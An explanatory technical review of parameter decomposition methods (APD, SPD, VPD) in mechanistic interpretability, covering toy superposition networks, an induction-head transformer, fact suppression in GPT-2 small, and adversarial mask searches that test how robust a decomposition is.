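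The decomposition also simplifies the network less than one might expect from its 100 subcomponents. Each matrix has rank 50, so singular value decomposition would describe the two matrices with 100 pieces, most of which would be in use whenever a feature is on. When one feature is on, SPD uses about 51 pieces, one from the input matrix and the 50 that make up the undivided output matrix.

### Why APD split the output matrix

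Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD split the output matrix into 100 parts in error, because k, the average number of components it could use on each input, was badly chosen. This explanation is consistent with the k of 1.28 that Braun and colleagues used. Inputs have one active feature on average, and each active feature needs one component for its function. A separate component for the output matrix would also be needed on the 63% of inputs with at least one active feature, which brings the average to about 1.63 components. APD's penalty on high rank would also have discouraged a rank-50 component.

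The researchers give several other reasons for preferring SPD's answer. Some of APD's components partly represented a secondary function, a problem SPD's masks did not show. SPD's neuron contributions were also closer than APD's to those of the target model, with less shrinkage. SPD's result also agreed better with then-unpublished theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

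These reasons show that SPD reproduces the network more accurately, but they don't independently establish how the output matrix should be decomposed. Here the researchers used SPD to choose between two decompositions, rather than comparing it with a known one as they did for the superposition networks.

### Setting the minimality weight

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran SPD on the one-layer network with several weights for the minimality penalty, including unsuitable ones, and looked at which subcomponents were important when a single feature was on.

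When the weight was too low, many subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same feature. The masked network could still produce the right output, but the description was longer than necessary. At a suitable weight, each feature had one important subcomponent in the input matrix, and the output matrix had 50 important subcomponents.

When the weight was too high, the importances of needed subcomponents fell well below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose. The block in the output matrix also broke up into roughly one subcomponent per feature, many of which had small importances for other features too. This happens because spreading small importances over many subcomponents can lower the penalty. With p = 2, fifty subcomponents with an importance of 1 have a total penalty of 50 before weighting. A hundred subcomponents, one with an importance of 0.8 and the rest with 0.1, have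 a total of only 0.64 + 0.99 = 1.63. If the weight is large enough, this reduction outweighs the extra error in the output.

The result resembles APD's, with about 100 parts in the output matrix. So the number of parts SPD finds in that matrix depends on the setting, and the argument for 50 parts is that reconstruction error is lower at the middle value.

A researcher who didn't know the answer would find it harder to notice a weight that is too low than one that is too high, because the masked network still works well when the weight is too low. The researcher would have to raise the weight and see whether the output stays right with fewer subcomponents. Goodfire acknowledged that it had tested SPD only on models where it knew what to look for.

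### Functions spread over several layers

In larger networks, a single computation may span several layers. To test this case, Bushnaq and colleagues used two more networks with the same task. One has 100 functions and two layers of 25 neurons each. The other has 102 functions and three layers of 17 neurons each. Each layer adds its results to the same 1,000-dimensional vector, so several layers can contribute to one output.

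Since every subcomponent lies in a single matrix, each layer's input matrix should have one subcomponent per function. The output matrices should again form one undivided block, which now spans all the layers. SPD found both patterns. In the two-layer network, the input matrices contained the 100 functions and the output matrices formed a block of rank 50. The three-layer network had 102 functions and a block of rank 51. The researchers sorted the subcomponents into these groups themselves, which was easy because they knew what the groups should be.

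These runs are a better test than the one-layer run of whether SPD finds the right number of subcomponents. SPD had 400 subcomponents per matrix for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one, several times more than it needed, so the setup did not force it to find one per function.

APD had decomposed the two-layer network but struggled with deeper ones, so success on the three-layer network is SPD's main advance in depth.

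The results for both deeper networks varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting values were unfavourable. The paper shows that SPD can find these decompositions, but doesn't report how often runs fail. A researcher who didn't know the right answer would need to compare several runs and decide which one to believe if they disagreed.

In the two-layer decomposition, the subcomponents' neuron contributions also tend to be slightly larger than those of the target model. This error does not appear in the one-layer or three-layer network. The researchers suspect poorly chosen settings but do not know the cause. If the subcomponents still add up to the original weights, other functions' subcomponents must subtract the excess. For example, if a function's own subcomponent supplies 105% of a contribution, the others must together supply −5%, so they are not completely separate from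 that function.

### Whether the output matrix explains anything

The undivided output matrix led to a dispute in the online discussion of the paper. A critic argued that SPD can do only two things with a matrix. It finds the directions of the incoming features if those directions are independent, and returns the whole linear map if there are too many features for that. In the 100-function network, SPD had recovered directions that the researchers had put there and had left the output matrix whole. The critic considered the output matrix the only interesting part because it has to turn the activations of 50 neurons into the results of 100 functions.

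The argument about the input matrix relies on linear independence. A hundred random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space almost certainly have this property, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Each feature therefore has an input direction whose inner product is nonzero with that feature's direction and zero with all the others, even though the features' directions are not perpendicular. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, while (0, 1.25) gives 0 and 1. Any matrix that receives these two features can be split along these vectors without interference.

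Bushnaq pointed out that the random directions overlap, so a trained network might not separate them perfectly. But he accepted that an exact separation was possible, and that overlaps of this size, typically about 0.03, were unlikely to matter much. The clean result for the input matrix is therefore weak evidence of how well SPD would work when a matrix's input has too few dimensions to separate the features exactly.

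Bushnaq replied that a single linear map was the right description of the output matrix, because the network applies the same map to everything the neurons produce. He agreed that the neurons' input weights should split into one piece per function, but he did not expect their output weights to do the same. Reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise for little benefit. He had once assumed the opposite in his own theoretical work, until the researcher Linda Linsefors corrected him.

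The noise would arise because the network has 100 functions but only 50 neurons, which can hold at most 50 independent activation patterns. No set of 100 input directions can therefore each respond to one function's pattern and ignore the other 99. If the output matrix were split into one piece per function, most pieces would respond to many functions at once. No ReLU follows the output matrix in the one-layer network, so nothing would remove the unwanted responses, and ablating a supposedly irrelevant piece would change the output.

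Bushnaq rejected the claim that SPD can find only an exact basis or the whole map, because a ReLU after the matrix can make a finer split possible. In the pentagon network, the final matrix, Wᵀ, and the inserted identity matrix both receive five overlapping features in two dimensions. Wᵀ can be split into five pieces, one for each output. When one feature is on, the bias and the ReLUs set the other four outputs to zero, so only one piece is needed. The identity matrix has no ReLU directly after it, so its two pieces cannot usefully be split further.

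The critic also thought SPD could not find more active subcomponents in a matrix than it has rows or columns, whichever is larger, and the toy results don't show whether this is true.

| Matrix | Size | Rank | Subcomponents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix, 5 features | 2 × 5 | 2 | 5 |
| First matrix, 40 features | 10 × 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Inserted identity, small | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inserted identity, large | 10 × 10 | 10 | 10 |
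| Input matrix, one-layer network | 50 × 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Output matrix, one-layer network | 1,000 × 50 | 50 | 50 |

SPD found more subcomponents than the rank in three of the six matrices, but never more than the matrix's larger dimension. Bushnaq conceded that none of the paper's toy models directly showed SPD exceeding that dimension, though he saw no reason why it couldn't. He mentioned a very preliminary result from a tiny language model, where one matrix had far more active subcomponents than its larger dimension.

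The discussion also produced a test case in which a language model layer recognises more known pairs of words than it has input dimensions. Bushnaq's first thought was that SPD should find one subcomponent of the input matrix for each pair, active only for that pair. A toy model of this kind would test the disputed claim directly, because its input features could not all have independent directions.

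The critic also objected to weight faithfulness, arguing that if a network uses the same weights for several computations at once, its mechanisms should add up to more than its weights. Bushnaq answered that mechanisms cannot outnumber the weights, even though features can outnumber the dimensions of an activation space. In the pentagon network's first matrix, for example, the five columns overlap in the two-dimensional activation space, but the matrix has ten weights, two for each column. As vectors in parameter space, the five subcomponents are therefore perpendicular, and they add up exactly to the original matrix.

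The critic and Bushnaq never agreed about real language models. In transformers, the standard architecture for such models, the output matrix of every layer of neurons has a direct route to the final output that avoids later nonlinear steps. The critic worried that SPD would therefore leave all these matrices undivided. Bushnaq thought that if networks do use them as single linear maps, SPD should show that. The critic also expected trained networks to arrange their features so that interference between them is often helpful, since networks can exploit structure in the world. Bushnaq doubted that this could work in general, and said that if it did, he would take it as evidence against the whole superposition picture.

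Bushnaq's account of the output matrix is convincing for this network because 50 neurons cannot keep 100 functions separate. But the critic is right that the decomposition does not solve the central puzzle, since calling the output matrix one linear map does not explain how 50 neurons serve 100 functions.

### A flaw in the test network

The neurons may not be computing 100 functions in the intended way. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the network's apparent success to an unintended feature of its design. Their co-author Stefan Heimersheim had helped develop the network.

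The accident lies in the residual connection. It is supposed to carry each x unchanged to its own output, but the 100 random directions overlap slightly, so a little of every feature leaks into the other 99 outputs. The neurons have to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Their actual task for feature i is therefore

ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the mixing matrix M holds the corrections. If one feature is on at strength 1 and its direction overlaps another by 0.03, the neurons should write −0.03 to the other output.

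This extra work allows a lower error. If 50 neurons compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the other 50, the average squared error per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833, because the average of ReLU(x)² between −1 and 1 is 1/6 and only half of the functions contribute that error. The trained network reached about 0.06, which had looked like evidence of computation in superposition.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the network without the residual connection and added the mixing matrix to the training targets so they could vary its size. When they set the matrix to zero, the trained network's error no longer fell below 0.0833. As they increased it, the error first fell almost linearly, then rose once the mixing became large. A random symmetric matrix of a suitable size gave almost the same results as the original design.

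Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing matrix, then continued training it on the plain ReLU task. The error immediately rose to 0.0833 or higher. If the mixing had only helped training find the solution, the solution should have kept its advantage after the switch.

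Most of the neurons' input and output directions also lie in the space spanned by the mixing matrix's 50 or so strongest positive directions. The researchers built weights from the mixing matrix, without training, that beat 0.0833 for some sizes of the matrix. However, these weights differed from the trained ones in several ways, and nobody has fully worked out how the trained network operates.

SPD may still have decomposed the network correctly despite this finding. It has to describe whatever the target model does, including its response to an unintended task, and each feature may still have its own subcomponent in the input matrix. But the researchers based their expected answer on the belief that the network computed 100 functions in superposition. Without that belief, SPD's agreement with the expected answer is weaker evidence than the results on the superposition networks, where the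 mechanisms are clear from the weights. The same doubt probably applies to the two- and three-layer networks, which share the task and the random directions, although Bhagat and colleagues studied only the one-layer version.

Bushnaq agreed that the network was not as good a test as the group had hoped. He suggested that part of the problem was the squared error used in training, which penalises large individual errors too little. Suppose a network can either get half of its outputs exactly right and miss the rest by 1, or miss every output by 0.75. The average squared errors are 0.5 and 0.56, so training favours computing only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, the averages are 0.5 and 0.32, so training favours approximating all of them.

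In practice, without the residual connection and with the fourth power in place of the square, the network learns all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven of its 50 neurons for each. Most of its mechanism is now understood, so it could serve as the test of computation in superposition that the original network was meant to be.

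## Induction heads and two facts in GPT-2 small

The toy networks in the SPD paper each take one list of numbers and return another. Language models process sequences of tokens, and most are transformers, which use attention layers to move information between tokens. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to two transformers. One was a tiny model trained on a copying task that forces it to learn a known mechanism. This avoids the doubt about which mechanism the 100-function network learned. The other was GPT-2 small, which they decomposed using two sentences about athletes.

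### How attention works

An attention layer multiplies each token's activations x by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are the token's query q, its key k and its value z. One token's query and another token's key determine how much the first token draws on the second, and the value is what the second token passes on. For tokens i and j, the score is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Token i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. In a language model, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

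Suppose a token has the query (2, 0) and can attend to two tokens with the keys (1.5, 1) and (0, 3). The inner products are 3 and 0, and dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.12 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into shares of about 89% and 11%. If the two values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the token receives about (0.89, 0.11).

One subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix can together implement a simple rule. The query subcomponent responds to a property of the token receiving information, and the key subcomponent responds to a property of the token supplying it. Their contribution to the attention score is proportional to the product of the two responses, so it is large only when both properties are present.

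### The induction task

Each training sequence has 64 tokens. A special token, s, appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The rest are random tokens from a vocabulary of 128. The model has to predict the token that followed the first s, which Christensen and Smith call m. If the sequence is "D R s K B … s", the answer is K.

One attention layer cannot solve this. The last s would have to find m, but nothing in m's own activations shows that it came after an s. The solution takes two steps:

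1. In the first layer, m attends to the token before it and receives the information that this token was an s.
2. In the second layer, the last s attends to the token that carries this information, and copies its identity to the output.

An induction head is an attention head that carries out the second step. Language models use these heads to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, 16 activations per token and no layers of neurons.

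### A predictor that sees other tokens

SPD's original predictor receives information about one token at a time. Christensen and Smith use the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" to show why this is a problem. The second "bank" probably matters more to the model's output at "manager". But if both occurrences of "bank" have the same activations, the predictor must give a subcomponent the same importance at both.

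This problem mainly affects the value matrix, because two tokens with identical values can receive very different shares of attention. Queries and keys often differ a little between the two occurrences, since many models add information about position before computing them. In some newer models, which add it afterwards, the problem affects all three matrices.

The induction model adds position information only to queries and keys, so the first layer's value matrix receives the same activations at both copies of s. The model's output depends on the value at the first s but not at the last. A predictor that receives only one token's activations would have to mark both as important.

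Christensen and Smith therefore placed a small attention network, with one layer and one head, in front of the predictors. For each token, it gathers information from the whole sequence and joins it to that token's activations. Each subcomponent's predictor computes the subcomponent's importance from the combined vector. The network also learns how much weight to give relative positions in both directions, so the importance at one token can depend on later tokens.

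The table gives training steps per second on the induction model. The batch size was 64, except in the last column, where it was 4 because of limited memory.

| What the predictor receives | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner activation | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Whole activation vector | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Attention, ordinary code | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
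| Attention, optimised code | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

At 64 tokens, the attention network slows training by about a sixth. At 1,024 tokens, the slowdown is a third with optimised code and more than three quarters without it. The predictor in VPD also uses attention in both directions, but has eight layers instead of one.

### What SPD found in the induction model

Christensen and Smith decomposed the query, key and value matrices of both layers, with 100 subcomponents available for each. They counted how many were active on average at each kind of token, and how many different ones each matrix used overall.

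| Matrix | First s | m | Last s | Random token | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

This pattern matches the two-step solution. In the first layer, m supplies the query and the first s supplies the key and value. In the second layer, the last s supplies the query and m supplies the key and value. The only notable activity outside this pattern is in the first layer's key matrix, whose single subcomponent is also active on about 18% of random tokens.

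Christensen and Smith also examined the first layer's key subcomponent. It matches the token at one position to the position that follows, which is how m attends to its predecessor. When they left position information out of m's query, the share of m's attention on the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The second layer's value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to convey which token m is. A single rank-one subcomponent can write only multiples of one vector, so the 128 tokens would differ only in the strength of the signal. The matrix has eleven subcomponents, far fewer than one per token, so the tokens must share them, with about five active at a time. The paper does not work out what each of the eleven represents.

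As a baseline, Christensen and Smith split each matrix with singular value decomposition and repeatedly removed whichever piece changed the output least, until the error passed a limit. SPD matched the output with fewer pieces. But the baseline is handicapped because it removes each piece for every token at once and can remove only the weakest piece left in each matrix. A strong but useless piece therefore stays until all the weaker ones in its matrix are gone, including any necessary ones.

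### The mismatch in the first layer's attention

The subcomponents added up to the original weights almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁹. When the importances were used directly as masks, the KL divergence from the target model's output was only 0.0001, whether all the matrices were replaced at once or one at a time.

Christensen and Smith trained to minimize the output error, so its small size is weaker evidence than it appears. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on this error makes it uninformative.

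Christensen and Smith also compared the attention shares in the two networks and found a KL divergence of 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. They do not discuss the difference, and how to interpret it depends on which tokens it comes from.

The average divergence of 0.385 could come from tokens that have no role in the task. The decomposition had to match the output only at the last token, so SPD could remove the first layer's queries everywhere except at m. Attention would then spread evenly at those other tokens, whatever the target model does there. But if the target model attended sharply to the previous token at all 64 positions, spreading attention evenly at nearly all of them would give an average divergence of about 3.2. This explanation would therefore require the target model's attention to be fairly diffuse at most tokens.

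The mismatch could also occur at m itself. If all of m's attention goes to the first s in the target model, a divergence of 0.385 means only 68% goes there in the decomposed network. The output could still be right, because the decomposition has switched off the first layer's values at all other tokens. The remaining 32% of the attention would carry no information, and m would receive the same information from the first s at about two thirds of its strength.

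The output error cannot distinguish between these cases. The table of active subcomponents is good evidence that SPD found the two steps and the tokens involved in each, but it does not establish that the decomposed first layer computes attention as the target model does. Comparing the two networks' attention at m alone would show whether it does.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a layer of neurons between two weight matrices (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). Christensen and Smith decomposed the model on the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", whose last words it predicts correctly. They trained the decomposition for 20,000 steps, using both sentences at every step, with 768 subcomponents available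 per matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe this experiment as applying SPD to a single layer, but Christensen and Smith say their training replaces random subsets of the decomposed layers, and they discuss subcomponents in both the first layer and the last. They gave each predictor the token's whole activation vector here instead of using their attention-based design, so the induction model remains the only test of that design.

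The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99% reduction in size. However, attention layers with no active query or key subcomponents still run.

### New mechanisms in unused weights

With so little data, a decomposition can reproduce the target model's output without describing how the model produces it. Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2 small, so training can build a new, shorter mechanism from the unused weights and mark the original mechanism as unimportant. For "Tiger Woods plays golf", a few rank-one subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the output. Christensen and Smith often saw a version of this, in which the last layer kept more subcomponents active than it should have, which let the other layers use very few.

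Weight faithfulness does not rule this out, because other subcomponents can cancel the new ones in the sum. With more data, the new subcomponents would cause large errors on other sentences, but this dataset contains hardly any other sentences.

Christensen and Smith countered the problem with partial reconstruction losses, which replace only a random subset of the decomposed layers at each step and leave the rest of the target model intact. One version uses the importances as masks, and the other draws random masks.

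Suppose an early layer of the target model adds 5 to the score for "golf" and the last layer adds nothing. A false decomposition removes the early contribution and adds 5 in the last layer instead.

| Layers replaced | From the early layer | From the last layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Early layer only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last layer only | 5 | 5 | 10 |

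Replacing only one of the two layers exposes the false mechanism, which stays hidden when both are replaced. SPD's layerwise loss would also catch this example, but the partial losses cover larger subsets too, so they can catch a false mechanism that spans several layers. In the GPT-2 run, each partial loss had a weight of 10, compared with 0.1 for the losses that replace everything at once or one matrix at a time. Christensen and Smith do not give figures for runs with and without the partial losses, so it is hard to say how much these losses helped.

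The partial losses also can't rule out a token-by-token split within each matrix. The two sentences have fewer than 20 tokens between them, and a matrix in the first MLP receives a 768-dimensional vector for each. With so few vectors in that many dimensions, they are almost certainly linearly independent. The matrix can therefore be split, like the input matrix of the 100-function network, into pieces that each respond to exactly one token, plus leftover pieces that respond to none. These pieces add up to the original weights, and each token needs only one of them. Ablating the others by any amount doesn't change the output on these sentences, because they always receive zero. A piece that is active only on "Bryant" could therefore appear even if GPT-2 small has no mechanism specific to that name.

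More data would close this gap. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed the input matrix of the same MLP on 2 billion tokens, using 24,576 pieces with an average of 32 active at a time. Unlike SPD, their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations. But with that much text, a piece has to be useful across many sentences, and checking whether any piece still responded mainly to one athlete would be informative.

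### Suppressing the two facts

Christensen and Smith found two subcomponents in the first MLP that were active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one that was active only on "Woods". To test them, they changed the weights of the original GPT-2 small. For a subcomponent with output direction u and input direction v, both scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ.

This removes everything the matrix writes along u in response to v, including any part that belongs to other subcomponents. For example, if W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and u and v are both (1, 0), the first row becomes (0, 1) and the second stays the same. The edit acts on the target model, so its effect cannot come from a mechanism that exists only in the decomposed network.

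The edits significantly reduced the probability of the correct sport for the targeted athlete and had much less effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, the strongest effect required suppressing the directions for both names. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" by itself is closely associated with basketball, whereas "Tiger" is not usually a name.

Christensen and Smith also tried the edits on 100 other facts written by GPT-5, such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo da Vinci", and found these largely unaffected. The edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". They conclude that the edits suppressed only the link from athlete to sport, which agrees with earlier evidence that language models store the two directions of a fact separately.

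A simpler explanation fits the same results. The edits may have made it harder for the model to recognise the name, which would impair its recall of every fact about the athlete. The 100 other facts would hardly reveal this, since few of them probably involve either man. The reversed prompt does not test it either, because there the model has to produce the name rather than recognise it.

Research on knowledge editing uses more demanding tests. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three usual ones: whether the edit works on the original prompt, whether it carries over to paraphrases, and whether it leaves unrelated prompts alone. Some newer benchmarks also check related facts. Christensen and Smith tested their edit on the original and unrelated prompts. Asking the edited model where Bryant was born, or which team he played for, would help show whether they had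 removed the sport or the name.

All of this evidence comes from ablation, and Christensen and Smith did not test the decomposition under worst-case masks. Still, the experiment shows that ablating directions found by SPD can have a strong and fairly selective effect on an ordinary language model.

### Where the facts are stored

Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate as early as the first MLP. An influential 2022 result by Meng and colleagues instead located facts mainly in MLPs near the middle of the network. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) summarises their account, in which the first matrix of an MLP detects the subject and the second retrieves the associated fact.

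Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the fact, then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Christensen and Smith ran it on their own two sentences, and it pointed to all the MLPs from layer 0, the first, to layer 5. They think attention moves the information to other tokens after those layers.

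They also argue that successfully editing a fact at some layer does not show that the layer stores it. An edit links an input direction to a new output direction, and any MLP that the information passes through can hold such a link. If an early layer has already turned "Kobe Bryant" into "basketball", for example, an edit to a later layer can turn "basketball" into "football". They cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues that reached the same conclusion.

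Christensen and Smith also set the whole MLP at the best layer for editing to zero, and GPT-2 small still predicted "basketball". They consider this conclusive proof that the fact is not there, but it shows only that the model can do without that layer when the others are intact. Another layer could supply the same information, just as when a and b are both 1, removing either one leaves min(a + b, 1) unchanged. The same test cannot confirm that the fact is in the first MLP either. Setting that layer to zero reduces the probability of "basketball" to zero, but they point out that it also destroys the model's general ability to work.

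In some other models, tracing and editing agree better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that both methods pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. The layers vary between models. According to *Moir* (2026), causal tracing points to layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 8 to 14 in OLMo2-7B, both 32-layer models. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that edits to medical facts worked best in layers 4 to 8 of two Llama models. An early location in GPT-2 small is therefore plausible, but two sentences about athletes cannot show whether the first MLP stores their sports or only recognises their names.

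## Whether random ablations are a strong enough test

A subcomponent counts as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same under every permitted combination of masks. SPD's training draws only one random combination for each input at each step. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues relied on the intuition that all combinations are "checked with some probability". But in a network with thousands of unimportant subcomponents, the most damaging combinations are so improbable that no training run would draw them.

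### Ten thousand small effects

In the earlier example, 10,000 unneeded circuits each add or subtract 0.001. If half add and half subtract, they cancel out, but removing only those that subtract raises the output by 5. If each circuit is one subcomponent with a predicted importance of 0, random masks make its contribution vary with a standard deviation of 0.001/√12, or about 0.00029. The standard deviation of a sum of independent contributions grows with the square root of their number, so the output's standard deviation is 100 times as large, about 0.03.

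The average squared error under random masks is therefore about 0.0008, while the worst is 25, about 30,000 times larger. Drawing more samples would hardly help, because a shift of more than 0.15 should occur only about once in five million draws, and the chance that all 10,000 masks fall on the damaging side of ½ is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. By comparison, the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model drew masks for about 10¹⁰ tokens.

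If N subcomponents have effects of equal size, half in each direction, the worst shift is √(3N) times the standard deviation under random masks. This ratio is about 5.5 for ten subcomponents, 17 for a hundred and 173 for ten thousand. Random masks therefore detect a few large errors well but many small ones poorly. For example, they easily detected the six-piece split of the identity matrix, where the worst squared error on the input (1, 0) is 1, only six times the average.

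Random masks also cover only a small region of the permitted mask values. The average of 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always between 0.49 and 0.51, so the unimportant subcomponents, as a group, are always about half present. Training therefore never includes the network researchers want to study, in which nearly all of these subcomponents are removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of the language model with the same settings but only random masks. It predicted text much worse at low values of r, where little remains of the unimportant subcomponents. They also found that, in decompositions trained this way, some permitted masks gave "worse-than-random" reconstruction loss.

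Random masks would be a strong enough test if the average error were exactly zero. The error is never negative and changes continuously with the masks, so a zero average would mean zero error for every allowed mask. But training never brings the average to exactly zero, and when the average is merely small, the error can still be large for some masks.

### How VPD searches for damaging masks

VPD still trains on random masks, but adds a second loss that uses masks chosen to make the error as large as possible. The mask is m = g + (1 − g) × r, as in SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues call r the source. In the adversarial reconstruction loss, an optimiser sets the sources in repeated steps:

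1. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence between its output and the target model's.
2. Compute how this error would change with each source.
3. Move each source in the direction that increases the error.
4. Reset any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1, which keeps the masks in the permitted range.

This procedure is projected gradient ascent. Suppose two subcomponents with an importance of 0 add 0.3r₁ and −0.3r₂ to the output, and the sources start at 0.6 and 0.5. The output is then off by 0.03, so the squared error is 0.0009. If each step moves each source by 0.1, five steps bring r₁ to 1 and r₂ to 0. The squared error is now 0.09, which is 100 times the starting value and six times the average under random masks.

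The search can ablate subcomponents only as far as their predicted importances allow. When it finds a damaging combination of ablations, training can either change the subcomponents so that the combination does no harm or raise some importances so that it is no longer permitted. The minimality penalty discourages raising importances. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* accordingly describes the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance.

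Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks mainly because training could otherwise stall early. The random masks also stop training from improving the worst case at the expense of the average.

### Masks that must work on many inputs

An unrestricted search could fit a different set of masks to the interference on each input. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to use the same sources on many inputs, so that it has to find systematic faults.

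Suppose each of the 10,000 subcomponents raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others, at random. With separate masks for each input, the search can still shift the output by about 5. If the same masks are used for 128 inputs, the best choice shifts the average output by only about 0.35, because the effects of removing a subcomponent mostly cancel across inputs. But if the same 5,000 subcomponents lower the output on every input, shared masks can still shift it by 5 on all 128.

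When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues start with new sources for each batch and share them across its texts. Training uses a scheme that needs less compute, in which each token position in the batch has its own sources, and these carry over from one step to the next while the texts change. Different texts therefore don't share sources within a step, but each source has to be effective across a long series of texts. An update typically moves a source by around 0.01, so at three updates per step, moving a source from 0 to 1 takes about thirty steps.

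Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the training scheme is efficient but not principled. The decomposition might trap the search in a local maximum, where no small change to the sources increases the error even though much worse masks exist. The training loss would then be low because the search had missed those masks, so they use new sources for evaluation.

### Delta-components

The search also covers the Delta-components Δ, which hold whatever the subcomponents leave out of each matrix. VPD fixes their importance at 0, so both the random and the adversarial masks can remove any amount of them. If the output depended on something in Δ, removing it would increase the error, and training would have to move that computation into the subcomponents.

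VPD's penalty on the size of Δ is a second safeguard, because training never satisfies the reconstruction losses perfectly. At the end of the language model run, the mean squared entry of Δ was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. The penalty has a weight of ten million, so it still accounts for 24.0 of the final training loss of 24.6. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of the decomposition's quality. Leaving out Δ with all other masks at 1 raises the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

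The test of Δ is weaker than the test of the subcomponents, because each Δ has only one mask per token, however complicated it is. The query matrices have 768 rows and columns but only 512 subcomponents, so Δ must have a rank of at least 256 if the original matrix has full rank. If two parts of Δ cancelled each other, the search could not remove one without the other. The small size of Δ limits how much this could matter.

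### How robust the language model's decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, with searches of different lengths. The table's result for random masks comes from a separate evaluation of theirs that masked random subsets of the matrices, so it is only roughly comparable. The figure for zeroed weights comes from a footnote in the web version of their paper.

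| Masks | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 |
| Adversarial, 20 steps | 0.83 |
| Adversarial, 40 steps | 1.35 |
| Adversarial, 80 steps | 3.84 |
| Adversarial, 160 steps | 25.3 |
| Adversarial, 320 steps | 40.2 |
| All weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that tokens the target model expects lose a little more than half of their probability, on a geometric average. Bushnaq and colleagues note that text generated under 20-step masks is still not entirely nonsensical.

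A divergence of 25 is large, even though it looks moderate next to the last row. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. Zeroing the matrices is worse than uniform guessing, probably because each token's embedding then goes almost straight to the output and produces confident wrong predictions. After 160 steps, the masked model is also much worse than uniform guessing, although the search has altered only what is unimportant according to the decomposition.

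These figures show the worst masks that each search found, not the worst that exist. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive. They expect that better searches during training could make decompositions substantially more robust.

The researchers usually keep the number of steps times the step size at about 2, so a longer search makes finer adjustments. If they did so here, the 20-step search could already move a source across its whole range, and the longer searches did more damage because they were more precise. That would suggest that the worst masks are rare and finely tuned, but not that the masks found in 20 or 40 steps are harmless.

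Mechanistic faithfulness is all-or-nothing by definition, but in practice researchers measure how much the error grows as the search over masks gets stronger. A single error figure therefore means little without the number of search steps, the step size and the rule for sharing masks.

### A six-piece explanation that passes the random test

The same weakness affects explanations of single predictions. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that would still predict "her". They needed six subcomponents when they used the importances directly as masks, but 150 when they used random and adversarial masks.

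| Masks used to test the set | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial, 4 steps | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

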